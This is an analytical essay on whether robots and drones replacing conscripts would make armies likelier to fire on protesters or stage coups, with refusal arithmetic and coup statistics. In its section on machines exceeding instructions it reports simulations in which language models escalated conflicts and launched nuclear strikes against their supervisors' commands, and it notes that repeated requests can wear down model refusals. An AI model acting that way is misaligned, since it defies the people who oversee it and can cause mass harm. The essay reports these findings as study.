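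The example also treats all work as interchangeable, which is probably its least realistic assumption while riot lines and arrests still need people. If 15,000 of the 60,000 have to be there in person, the automated force fails once more than 5,000 of its 20,000 soldiers who aren't operators refuse, even if every machine and operator keeps working. The earlier result, that these soldiers could all refuse without stopping the force, no longer holds.

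The mixed army could easily find the same 15,000 among its 100,000 people, unless nearly everyone refused. So an automated force has a second weak point as long as machines can't do the work that puts people in front of a crowd.

### Choosing, watching and replacing operators

The ruler would choose operators for their loyalty. Suppose only 5 percent of them refuse, while half of the other soldiers do. Then 10,500 people refuse, or 35 percent of the professionals, the same share that stopped the force when refusals were spread evenly. But the force can still do the work of 76,500 people, so it holds. The operators' willingness to obey matters more than the army's average, and those few people would also be well placed to overthrow him.

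Operators are also easier to watch. A commenter on Roff's post suggested that a ruler could monitor remote operators through digital records and put them in a few buildings, where a few armed loyalists could control many unarmed operators. This was speculation about riot robots that hardly existed in 2016, but it is hard to dispute that a smaller force needs fewer guards. If it takes ten trusted men to watch a hundred conscripts, the ruler needs 7,000 to watch 70,000 conscripts but, at the same ratio, only 1,000 to watch 10,000 operators.

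Distance may also make operators more obedient. Human Rights Watch cites scholars who argue that unmanned systems make killing easier by separating soldiers from the battlefield, and some drone operators who compared strikes to a video game. Protesters can't chant to an operator in a distant building, but he goes home after his shift and may find that his neighbours know what he does.

The ruler can also replace those who refuse, if he has trained others to do their jobs. Suppose any professional can run the machines and the ruler fills the operators' posts first. If 20,000 professionals refused, the remaining 10,000 could keep all the machines running, which would be enough. The force would fail only after about 21,400, or 71 percent, had refused. South Korea's plan to teach everyone in its forces to fly basic drones would have this effect, although the government has military reasons for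 it. Operators are a bottleneck only if few others have their skills, and maintenance staff are likely to be harder to replace than the people who steer the machines.

Refusing can also take more than leaving a post. An operator who must approve every shot can stop the machine by doing nothing, but one who supervises drones that carry on unless he intervenes has to switch them off, which his superiors will notice at once. Human Rights Watch warned that one person may be unable to oversee a swarm of dozens of aircraft properly. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), US policy calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but a military system may act faster than a commander can intervene.

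Suppose half of the 10,000 operators in the example supervise machines of this kind. Refusing by inaction would then work only for the other half, and about 86 percent of them would have to do it to stop the force. In 1986, Marcos's Colonel Balbas saved lives by taking a long time to position his guns, which a colonel in charge of self-directing guns could not have done.

### Machines designed to decline orders

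The most developed reply to the claim that machines always obey is that engineers can design them to refuse some orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025), a law review article, argues that the law should require AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to follow the law rigorously. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order and, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, would also avoid illegal means of carrying out a legal one.

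O'Keefe et al. imagine a US president's cyber team killing a political rival by hacking his self-driving campaign bus and steering it off a bridge. A soldier ordered to do this would have a duty to disobey, and the threat of prosecution would give him a reason to. An article in Lawfare notes that "AI henchmen" have no fear of punishment, so a government that replaces people with AI loses this check unless someone designs a substitute.

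Some evidence suggests that such refusals are possible. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight language models 322 requests for help violating the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 percent of the time, and the best more than 98 percent. A high refusal rate may not be enough, because officers can ask again. If a model refuses 98 percent of requests and each answer is independent, it has a 64 percent chance of complying at least once in 50 attempts.

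The models in the experiment were chatbots that controlled no weapons. The prompts were openly criminal, whereas an officer in an uprising is more likely to tell a machine to clear a square of armed rioters. *The Law-Following AI Framework* itself calls the refusals fragile, since they may not continue under deliberate pressure or over long periods of independent work.

It also matters who decides what the machine refuses. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) points out that a machine which declines an order disobeys its user but not its developers. A conscript brings his own conscience into the army, whereas a machine has only the limits that someone built into it. If the ruler commissions the machine, he can leave those limits out. Malinowski similarly objected that unscrupulous governments could turn "the ethical switch off".

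Even a machine that followed the law perfectly might do little to restrain an autocrat, because autocrats write the law. A decree can make a march illegal and allow soldiers to shoot. The soldiers who refused to fire in Petrograd defied an order from the emperor, and a Chinese court-martial tried General Xu for his refusal. A law-following machine might have obeyed in both cases. Designers could also tell machines to follow international law or moral rules, but people disagree about which limits should override an order, as *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) acknowledges.

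The proposal has more promise in countries with independent courts. In *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the AI research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that they do not expect military AI to be blindly loyal to leaders by default. They think there will be pressure to make it follow the law. But they imagine a government that buys robots in a hurry during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first. The robots would then obey some illegal orders.

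They add that AI systems usually have less information about a situation than people do and are easier to fool. The Pavlovsky soldiers heard about the shootings from workers, but a machine that gets all its information from its commanders may never be told that a crowd is unarmed.

If the machines refused an order, they would probably refuse together, because copies of the same software tend to respond alike. In the example, this would leave the ruler with 20,000 soldiers, a third of what he needs. The refusal would be more sudden and complete than any mutiny by conscripts. That would be a strong protection in a country whose government accepted that possibility, but a ruler who expected to give orders the machines might refuse would have good reason to buy a different system.

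### Machines that fail or exceed their instructions

Machines can also fail to follow orders without anyone having planned it. *Warfare* (2026) says of autonomous weapons that "they don't forget their orders", but also lists hacking, mistakes and sometimes catastrophic software bugs. Human Rights Watch quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that a truly autonomous system may make choices its programmers did not predict. Human Rights Watch also claims in the same report that robots would have to follow orders. Both claims can be true if robots generally obey but sometimes go wrong in carrying out an order.

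Fewer refusals are needed to stop the force when some of its machines have failed. If a tenth of the machines are out of action, the automated force can do the work of 83,000 people instead of 90,000. It then fails when 28 percent of the professionals refuse rather than 33 percent, or about 3,700 operators rather than 4,300. Without refusals, faults would have to disable 43 percent of the machines to stop the force, which is unlikely unless a hacker or a bad software update hits many of them at once.

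Operators could also pass off refusals as equipment faults. AI targeting systems are hard for operators to understand or audit, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). A commander might therefore struggle to tell whether a drone is broken or its operator doesn't want to use it. This would resemble soldiers deliberately aiming high, though detailed logs might expose it.

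But a machine that ignores its instructions may still fire. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews simulations in which language models played military and political decision-makers. In one set, all five models tended to escalate conflicts. In another, with twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. These were role-playing exercises with no real weapons, so they are weak evidence of how a police drone would behave. They do show that a machine can disobey by using more violence than its commander wanted, rather than less, as protesters would hope.

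Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. They ask whether a military AI could allow that kind of disobedience, and say no one can currently verify that an advanced model will not escalate catastrophically.

Unpredictable machines are a problem for the ruler too. If a robot kills people at a peaceful march the ruler had decided to tolerate, he may face a larger crowd the next day and professional soldiers who no longer want to defend him. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are as exposed as others to losing control of autonomous AI. A cautious ruler would keep people in charge of each machine, and those operators could again refuse orders.

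### Suppliers who can refuse

A machine also depends on companies outside the army to write its software, run its networks and make its spare parts, and some of them could refuse to help the army during an uprising. Forethought warns that an army that relies on a single AI company has a single point of failure. It recommends that developers prohibit help with coups in their models' instructions and in their terms of service for government contracts.

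Companies and their staff have sometimes refused to help in a war or do military work. Elon Musk said he turned down a request in September 2022 to switch on his Starlink satellite network near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet with sea drones. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on the US military's Maven project, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies. The Chinese drone maker DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept getting its drones through resellers.

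A supplier's refusal matters less if the ruler has other suppliers. In the example, he fails if he loses 43 percent of the machines' work. If two companies each supply half of the machines, either can stop the force by switching its machines off. If four companies each supply a quarter, two have to switch theirs off. A ruler who expects trouble will want several suppliers, a state-owned one, or a foreign one whose government approves of him.

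Buying riot robots from abroad also gives the supplier's government influence over whether they keep working. That government could withhold updates from a ruler it wanted to see fall, much as Gorbachev withheld troops in 1989. It could also keep the robots running after the ruler's own technicians refused, much as Saudi troops helped to steady Bahrain's government.

A supplier's refusal would often have to take effect quickly to matter. Most of the killing in Iran in January 2026 happened over two nights. A company that stopped sending spare parts or ended a contract would have changed nothing in that time, because the machines already in the country would have kept working. Only a supplier that could shut its machines down remotely, and whose managers would do so within hours, could have intervened. A ruler who foresaw this would buy machines that work without a connection to the supplier.

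## Officers, coups and bargaining in a smaller professional force

A general usually decides whether to give an order before any private or operator can refuse it. In an army with a draft, that decision depends partly on whether he expects the conscripts to obey. If he thinks they won't shoot, he has a reason to keep them in barracks, whatever he thinks of the ruler. If machines replace the conscripts, he no longer has to guess what they will do. The ruler then depends on a smaller group of career soldiers who can bargain with him, stand aside or remove him.

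### Why generals fear a split

Generals want to keep their army united, because a divided army fights badly and may end up fighting itself. In *Staying Quartered*, Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham (2014) treat this as one of several reasons why armies refuse to move against an uprising. They compared ten crises since 2000 in which huge and mostly peaceful protests threatened a head of state who turned to the army for help. The army did not intervene in Serbia, Argentina, Georgia, Ukraine, Ecuador, Tunisia and Egypt, and obeyed in Bolivia, Iran and Bahrain. The disobedient armies tended to have internal splits and grievances over money, to dislike police work, to doubt that the order was legal, and to feel that they served the public more than the government.

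But these splits run between groups of officers. An officer who would carry out the order holds back because he knows other officers will resist and fears the two sides will start shooting at each other. Pion-Berlin and colleagues mention conscription only as a rival explanation, and their list of cases gives it little support. Six of the seven disobedient armies had conscripts, and so did two of the three obedient ones.

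Bou Nassif places the divide between senior officers and the officers below them, and his article *Generals and Autocrats* uses the relationship between the two groups to explain why armies behaved so differently across the Arab Spring. He argues that Egypt's top generals stayed loyal to Mubarak until the end in 2011 and still could not save him. If he is right about Egypt, much of the pressure on the generals from below came from career soldiers, who would remain in a force without conscripts.

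A general therefore gains much from replacing his conscripts with machines only if he thinks the conscripts are the main weak point. Suppose an order has to pass through colonels, captains and privates, and he gives each level a 90 percent chance of obeying. The order has a 73 percent chance of being carried out, or 81 percent if perfectly reliable machines replace the privates. If he gives the privates only a 40 percent chance of obeying, the machines raise the figure from 32 to 81 percent.

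Conscripts also give a reluctant general an excuse. He can tell the ruler that he would help but his men won't shoot, and the ruler can't easily check. General Waker used something like this in Bangladesh in 2024, when he told Hasina's office that his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown. His soldiers were volunteers, so the excuse doesn't depend on a draft. But a general whose force consists mostly of machines would not have this excuse. He would have to refuse in his own name, as General Xu did in Beijing, and Xu was court-martialed.

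Officers can also obey only in part. *Military Dissent and Protest* (Pion-Berlin 2022) summarises research on Latin America in which armies often deployed but adjusted their tactics to limit the risk to soldiers and protesters. An officer in charge of drones could do the same by flying them high, or by using the loudspeaker when the ruler wanted tear gas. This would be harder if the system logged every instruction and the ruler's staff could read the log.

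Protesters would have a harder time judging whether such an army would fire on them. If Cebul and Grewal are right, people take a draft as a sign that soldiers may not fire, and anyone can see whether a country has one. But hardly anyone outside the army can see a quarrel among colonels until it becomes public.

### How military leaders chose in forty crises

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, studied what they call the dictator's endgame, in which a mostly peaceful movement demands that the ruler go, the police can't contain it, and the ruler feels he has to call in the army. They started with 79 largely nonviolent campaigns against autocratic governments between 1946 and 2014, and kept the 40 in which the state had already used at least medium-scale repression, on the assumption that a ruler turns to the army only after his other forces have failed.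 They then recorded the military's initial response to each campaign. They called it a "loyalty shift" if the army declined to use large-scale force and didn't take power itself, whether it stayed in barracks or openly backed the protesters.

| Army's initial response | Cases | Leader gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repression | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 |
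| Coup | 6 | 6 | 1 of the 5 with data |

Military leaders chose repression more often than any other response, but slightly more of them abandoned the ruler, by one route or the other, than defended him. Of the 19 rulers whose armies used repression, 12 lost office within a year anyway. The coding also leaves out some of what generals fear, such as desertion. Iran in 1978 counts as repression because the army did shoot, although within months hundreds of its conscripts were deserting every day. Scholars also classify the same events differently. Egypt in 2011 is coded as a coup in this list but as an army staying on the sidelines in the study by Pion-Berlin and colleagues.

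Some scholars expect generals who fear a split in the army to hold back when the crowd is diverse and resembles the soldiers, because repression might then destroy discipline. Croissant and colleagues found that the movement fitted that description in 19 of the 21 cases in which the army abandoned the ruler (90 percent) and in 15 of the 19 cases of repression (79 percent). The gap is in the expected direction, but it is so small that they conclude the make-up of a movement does little to predict what the army will do.

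They did not test the effect of conscription. Conscript and volunteer armies both appear on each side of their list. Among the conscript armies, Poland's fired on workers in 1956 and 1970, while those of Czechoslovakia and East Germany stayed in barracks in 1989. Among the volunteer armies, Burma's shot protesters in 1988 and 2007, while the Philippine army changed sides in 1986.

Facts about the leadership were better predictors of repression. Armies repressed in 9 of 12 crises under military governments, but in only 5 of 14 under ruling parties and 3 of 12 under personal dictators. Where the ruler had stacked the top ranks with loyalists, 11 of 17 armies repressed, compared with 8 of the other 23. Where the army had a bad human rights record, 14 of 25 repressed, compared with 5 of the other 15. These numbers are small and the factors overlap, because a military government usually commands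 an army with a bad record. Still, all three factors concern people who would remain after a ruler replaced his conscripts.

Two of these factors might get stronger. A small force is easier for a ruler to fill with loyalists, because it needs fewer of them. The same people also carry out every operation, so each of them soon has something to answer for if the government falls. Conscripts who share the guilt go home after a year or two, but operators would stay in the force, and the machines' records would show who had given each command.

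### Two ways to abandon a ruler

An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. The traditional view is that a dictator keeps his army weak to prevent coups unless he needs a strong one to fight a serious threat from outside his regime. Jack Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that officers facing an uprising can not only repress the crowd or stage a coup but also stand aside and let the opposition win.

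In Paine's model, the ruler chooses what kind of army to have, knowing how each kind will later behave. A competent army can expect to survive a change of regime, so it fights for him only if the opposition is radical enough to destroy its officers too. A less competent army that depends on the ruler personally has more to lose if he falls, so he may prefer it even when he expects a large uprising.

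A much simplified version with invented numbers shows how the choice works and how machines might change it. The officers' present position under the ruler is worth 100 to them, and their position after a failed crackdown or a failed coup is worth 0. Governing the country themselves would be worth 140. If they stood aside, a moderate opposition would leave them with 70 and a radical one with 10. In a mixed army of conscripts and professionals, the officers think repression has a 60 percent chance of working and a coup has a 40 percent chance.

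| Officers' choice | Mixed army, moderate opposition | Mixed army, radical opposition | Small core with machines, moderate opposition | The same core, if coups also get easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repress | 60 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Stand aside | 70 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Stage a coup | 56 | 56 | 56 | 84 |
| Best choice | Stand aside | Repress | Repress | Coup |

The mixed army abandons the ruler when the opposition is moderate and defends him when it is radical, as Paine argues. In the third column, machines raise the chance that repression works to 80 percent because there are no privates left who might refuse. The officers then defend the ruler against a moderate opposition as well. In the last column, removing the conscripts also raises a coup's chance of success from 40 to 60 percent, and the officers do best by taking power themselves.

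The ruler can respond by offering the officers more. In the last column, their position must be worth a little over 105 before they prefer repression to a coup. With the mixed army, it would have had to be worth about 117 before they preferred repression to standing aside, so during an uprising he can still keep the small core on his side by offering less.

The ruler is in more danger when there is no uprising. The officers then compare 100 with the value of a coup. With the mixed army a coup is worth 56, which leaves him a comfortable margin. With the small core it is worth 84, and the officers would do better to remove him if the coup's chance of success passed 71 percent.

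These results depend on the numbers used. The 80 percent looks high, since repression kept the ruler in office for a year in only 7 of the 19 cases above, though none of those armies had many machines. The value of standing aside could also rise, because a new government would need people to run the machines it inherited, and operators with rare skills could expect to keep their jobs. If that value rose above 84, standing aside would be their best choice even when coups were easier. A ruler who understood this would prefer operators who couldn't expect to survive his fall, such as members of his own sect, foreigners like those in Bahrain's police, or men who had already killed for him.

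Officers gain bargaining power in an endgame whatever the size of the force. Croissant and colleagues note that top commanders can then demand political and economic concessions in return for defending the ruler. A ruler with a smaller force can pay each member more for the same total. But if a few thousand operators could stop the whole force by refusing to act, they could also demand a lot.

The ruler could also divide the machines between rival services. In the earlier example, where he needs the work of 60,000 people, two equal services would each control machines that do the work of 35,000. Either service could stop the repression by refusing to take part, because the other service and the 20,000 ordinary soldiers could do the work of only 55,000. With three equal services, losing one would still leave him enough, about 66,700, and a plotter in any of them would have to consider how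 the other two would respond. Rulers have often tried to balance their armies this way, with mixed results. In the forty crises, 28 rulers had some rival agency watching or balancing the army, and only 12 of those armies defended them.

### What tanks suggest about machines and coups

It is unclear whether coups would get easier. The nearest statistics concern armoured vehicles with crews. In *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022) found that more armoured vehicles per 100 ground troops went with fewer coup attempts between 1979 and 2019. The predicted chance of an attempt was 3.5 percent a year at the bottom of their scale and 1.8 percent for a fairly well-equipped army, with three or four vehicles per 100 soldiers. If those risks stayed constant for twenty years, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 51 percent at the bottom of the scale and about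 30 percent for the better-equipped army.

This is surprising, because tanks outside the presidential palace are the standard picture of a coup. Choulis and colleagues think that tanks make a failed coup more frightening. Plotters have to work in secret, so they can't be sure who will join them, and if they guess wrong, armoured units destroy each other in the capital. Officers who want to avoid that don't attempt a coup. A rival explanation is that new equipment keeps officers happy. The result held when Choulis and colleagues controlled for military spending, which is evidence against that explanation. It doesn't rule it out, because officers may value tanks more than the same money spent on something else.

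Tanks have several drawbacks for coup plotters that drones don't. Armies usually keep tanks outside the capital, so a column on the road reveals the plot. In Turkey in 2016, civilians blocked the gates of some bases before the tanks could leave, and in Moscow in 1991, civilians built barricades. Surveillance drones may already be flying over the capital for the police, and a crowd can't block them. Above all, destroying the other side's drones kills no fellow soldiers. If the fear of killing fellow soldiers is what deters coups, a fight between machines should deter them less.

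Plotters would still not know which units would join them, and that uncertainty protects rulers whatever equipment the force uses. But if fewer people are needed to run the force, plotters have fewer people to sound out.

### Algiers, April 1961

The best-known case of conscripts obstructing a coup took place in French Algeria in 1961. In January of that year President Charles de Gaulle won a referendum on letting Algerians decide their own future, and many career officers who had spent years fighting to keep Algeria French saw this as a betrayal. On the night of 21 April, four retired generals, Maurice Challe, Edmond Jouhaud, Raoul Salan and André Zeller, used a paratroop regiment of the Foreign Legion to seize Algiers. The Legion's men were volunteers, mostly foreigners, but most of the roughly 400,000 French soldiers in Algeria were conscripts.

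On the evening of 23 April, de Gaulle appeared on television and radio in his general's uniform and forbade all French people, above all soldiers, to obey the rebels' orders. Many conscripts heard him on transistor radios. Over the next two days, conscripts in many units refused orders, disabled vehicles or held back messages, and some locked up their officers. Challe gave himself up, and by the early hours of 26 April the putsch was over.

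Conscripts were only part of the reason the putsch failed. Most senior commanders waited to see who would win, the navy stayed loyal, and air force crews flew many transport planes out of reach of the rebels, who could have used them to send paratroopers to France. Two other paratroop regiments that followed the rebels had many conscripts. It is hard to say how long the putsch would have lasted if every conscript had obeyed his officers, but Challe could hardly have held Algeria with a few regiments.

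The conscripts found it easier to act together because they knew that the elected president wanted them to disobey, and each knew that the others had probably heard the same broadcast. Turkey's conscripts in 2016 had neither advantage at first. Some of those who blocked a bridge over the Bosphorus said afterwards that their officers had told them it was an exercise.

The conscripts at Algiers also did much of their obstructing from ordinary jobs, as drivers, signallers and clerks. These jobs have little effect on how an army treats protesters, and armies can automate some of them without a crowd noticing any difference. But a general attempting a coup depends on transport and communications, so a government that automated them to save manpower would remove some of the people who could quietly make a coup fail.

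### Conscription and coups in the statistics

Algiers was probably an exception. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, found no relationship between conscription and coups in democracies, or any other kind of collapse into authoritarian rule, in data that begin in 1817. Argentina had a draft when its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. So did Brazil in 1964, Greece in 1967 and Turkey in 1960, 1971 and 1980.

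Ingesson and colleagues think the idea that conscription guards against coups rests on two doubtful assumptions. One is that conscripts oppose coups, but conscripts helped carry out the 1973 coup in Chile. The other is that conscripts who oppose a coup can coordinate a refusal, which is hard in an army that works reasonably well. A draft also requires many professional officers to train each intake, and those officers hold most of the military skill. They conclude that the officers' attitude to democracy matters much more than how the privates joined.

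By contrast, Vasquez and Powell studied more than 170 successful coups from 1950 to 2009 and found that a democratic transition was over twice as likely to follow if the army included conscripts. They argue that an army drawn from all of society is more likely to share the public's wishes when it removes a government.

The two findings are compatible, because one is about whether elected governments fall to coups and the other is about what follows a successful coup, often one against a dictator. A draft could do nothing to prevent coups and still improve the aftermath. Something other than the draft could also explain the better outcomes after coups by conscript armies. Many coups by volunteer armies took place in former British colonies in Africa, such as Ghana and Nigeria, while many by conscript armies took place in Latin America, where countries were richer and had more experience of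 elections. If those differences explain the better outcomes, replacing conscripts with machines wouldn't change what happens after a coup.

There is also some evidence that conscription makes coup attempts more likely in anocracies, regimes between autocracy and democracy (Choulis 2021, *The Shield & Sword of the State?*). Choulis argues that a draft ties the army to the rest of society, which makes it easier for groups unhappy with a weak government to work with officers against it. A ruler of such a regime who replaced his conscripts might therefore face fewer coup attempts, although any successful coup might be less likely to end in democracy.

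Scholars dispute whether coups ever help democracy. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) argue in *Clouds with silver linings* that the answer depends on popular mobilisation. The protests in the forty crises above were by definition huge, yet coups led to lasting democracy far less often than loyalty shifts did. Protesters would be worse off if a smaller force led generals who would once have stood aside to take power instead.

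### Countries that ended or restored the draft

No government has yet replaced its conscripts with machines, so the nearest precedents are countries that switched to volunteer forces. The most useful is Argentina, which abolished its draft in 1994 after soldiers beat the conscript Omar Carrasco to death in his barracks. In December 2001 an economic collapse brought huge crowds into the streets, the police killed dozens of people, and President Fernando de la Rúa resigned. The army, by then made up of volunteers, stayed in its barracks.

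Argentina's conscript army had also declined to repress protesters in 1982, when the generals gave up power after losing the Falklands War. The army made the same choice with and without a draft, for reasons that had little to do with recruitment. By 2001 the law kept the armed forces out of domestic policing, and officers remembered the trials that had followed the dictatorship. The country has had no successful coup since it ended the draft, but it also had none in the eighteen years before. Brazil kept its draft and has had no successful coup since 1964.

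Autocracies provide less evidence. Morocco ended its draft in 2006 and brought it back in 2019. It had large protests in 2011, when it had no conscripts, and in 2025, when it did, but the police and gendarmerie handled both, so neither tested the army. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates introduced conscription in 2014, Kuwait revived it in 2017, and Jordan announced its return in 2025. All four are monarchies whose rulers had seen the Arab uprisings of 2011 in nearby countries. The rulers mostly cited national identity, discipline and jobs for young men. Whether or not these were their real reasons, they don't seem to have considered conscripts a serious danger to themselves.

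Lithuania restored its draft in 2015 and Sweden in 2017, mainly because of Russia. Governments worried about a neighbour want more soldiers, and they rarely discuss how a draft affects protests.

None of these cases shows what would happen if machines replaced conscripts. A government that ends its draft usually gets a smaller army that can do less, so it may run out of soldiers sooner if an uprising spreads. Replacing conscripts with machines removes the same people but keeps much of the army's capacity. Argentina offers some evidence of how volunteers behave when a president is desperate, but none about a president who no longer needs many of them.

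### What this means for autocracies

Replacing conscripts with machines helps an autocrat most when his commanders are already loyal. In 2011 Syria's senior officers were willing to keep fighting, but Assad lacked reliable men in the ranks, so machines would have helped him a great deal. Egypt's army in 2011 is harder to judge. If the generals were happy to see Mubarak go, machines would have changed nothing. If Bou Nassif is right that they wanted to save him but couldn't rely on the officers below them, machines would have helped only if the generals controlled them directly.

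In exchange, the autocrat depends more on the few people who run the force. They need fewer allies for a coup, and they no longer have to worry that thousands of conscripts might not go along with it. Some rulers would accept that trade, since they can watch, pay and rotate a small group but not a crowd. Others would remember that coups have removed far more dictators than protests have. According to figures cited by Croissant and colleagues, coups by soldiers or other insiders removed a third of the autocrats who fell between 1950 and 2012, and nonviolent mass protests removed 7 percent. But coups have become much rarer since the 1980s and more rulers now fall to protests, so the trade looks better today than it would have in 1970.

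A draft also gives ordinary people something to bargain with. Ingesson and colleagues found that countries with conscription were much more likely to extend the vote to more men in wartime. The predicted chance was 11.9 percent a year, compared with 2.3 percent for countries with conscription in peacetime and about 1.5 percent for countries without conscription. This rests on only 47 extensions, and conscription had no such link with other democratic reforms. The finding fits the idea that governments make concessions when they need men to risk their lives. A ruler who can fight with machines has one less reason to make them. He would still need taxes and workers, and most of today's autocracies already let people vote in elections that don't decide much, so the loss might be smaller than the history suggests.

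### What this means for democracies

Elected governments seldom need the army to survive a protest, so the main military dangers are a coup by officers and an elected leader who uses troops to stay in power. The evidence about coups suggests that a democracy loses little protection when it stops drafting soldiers. It could still lose some public trust in its armed forces. Choulis found that this trust is higher in European countries with conscription, and a small force running complicated machines would be more distant from most voters.

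South Korea has a draft, but when its elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, misused the army to impose martial law in December 2024, he relied mostly on career soldiers. About 270,000 conscripts elsewhere in the country played almost no part. Parliament voted to end martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the quick vote to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly, although career soldiers are commonly expected to obey.

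The career soldiers' reluctance worked in Seoul in 2024 because the operation needed hundreds of them inside a parliament building full of politicians, staff and cameras. A president who could close a parliament with drones and remotely controlled barriers would need far fewer people and could choose them in advance. Democracies can reduce that risk by law, for example by barring the armed forces from policing protests, as Argentina does, or by requiring officers from more than one service to approve any use of unmanned systems at home. Such laws constrain only people who are willing to follow them, as enough career soldiers were in Seoul.
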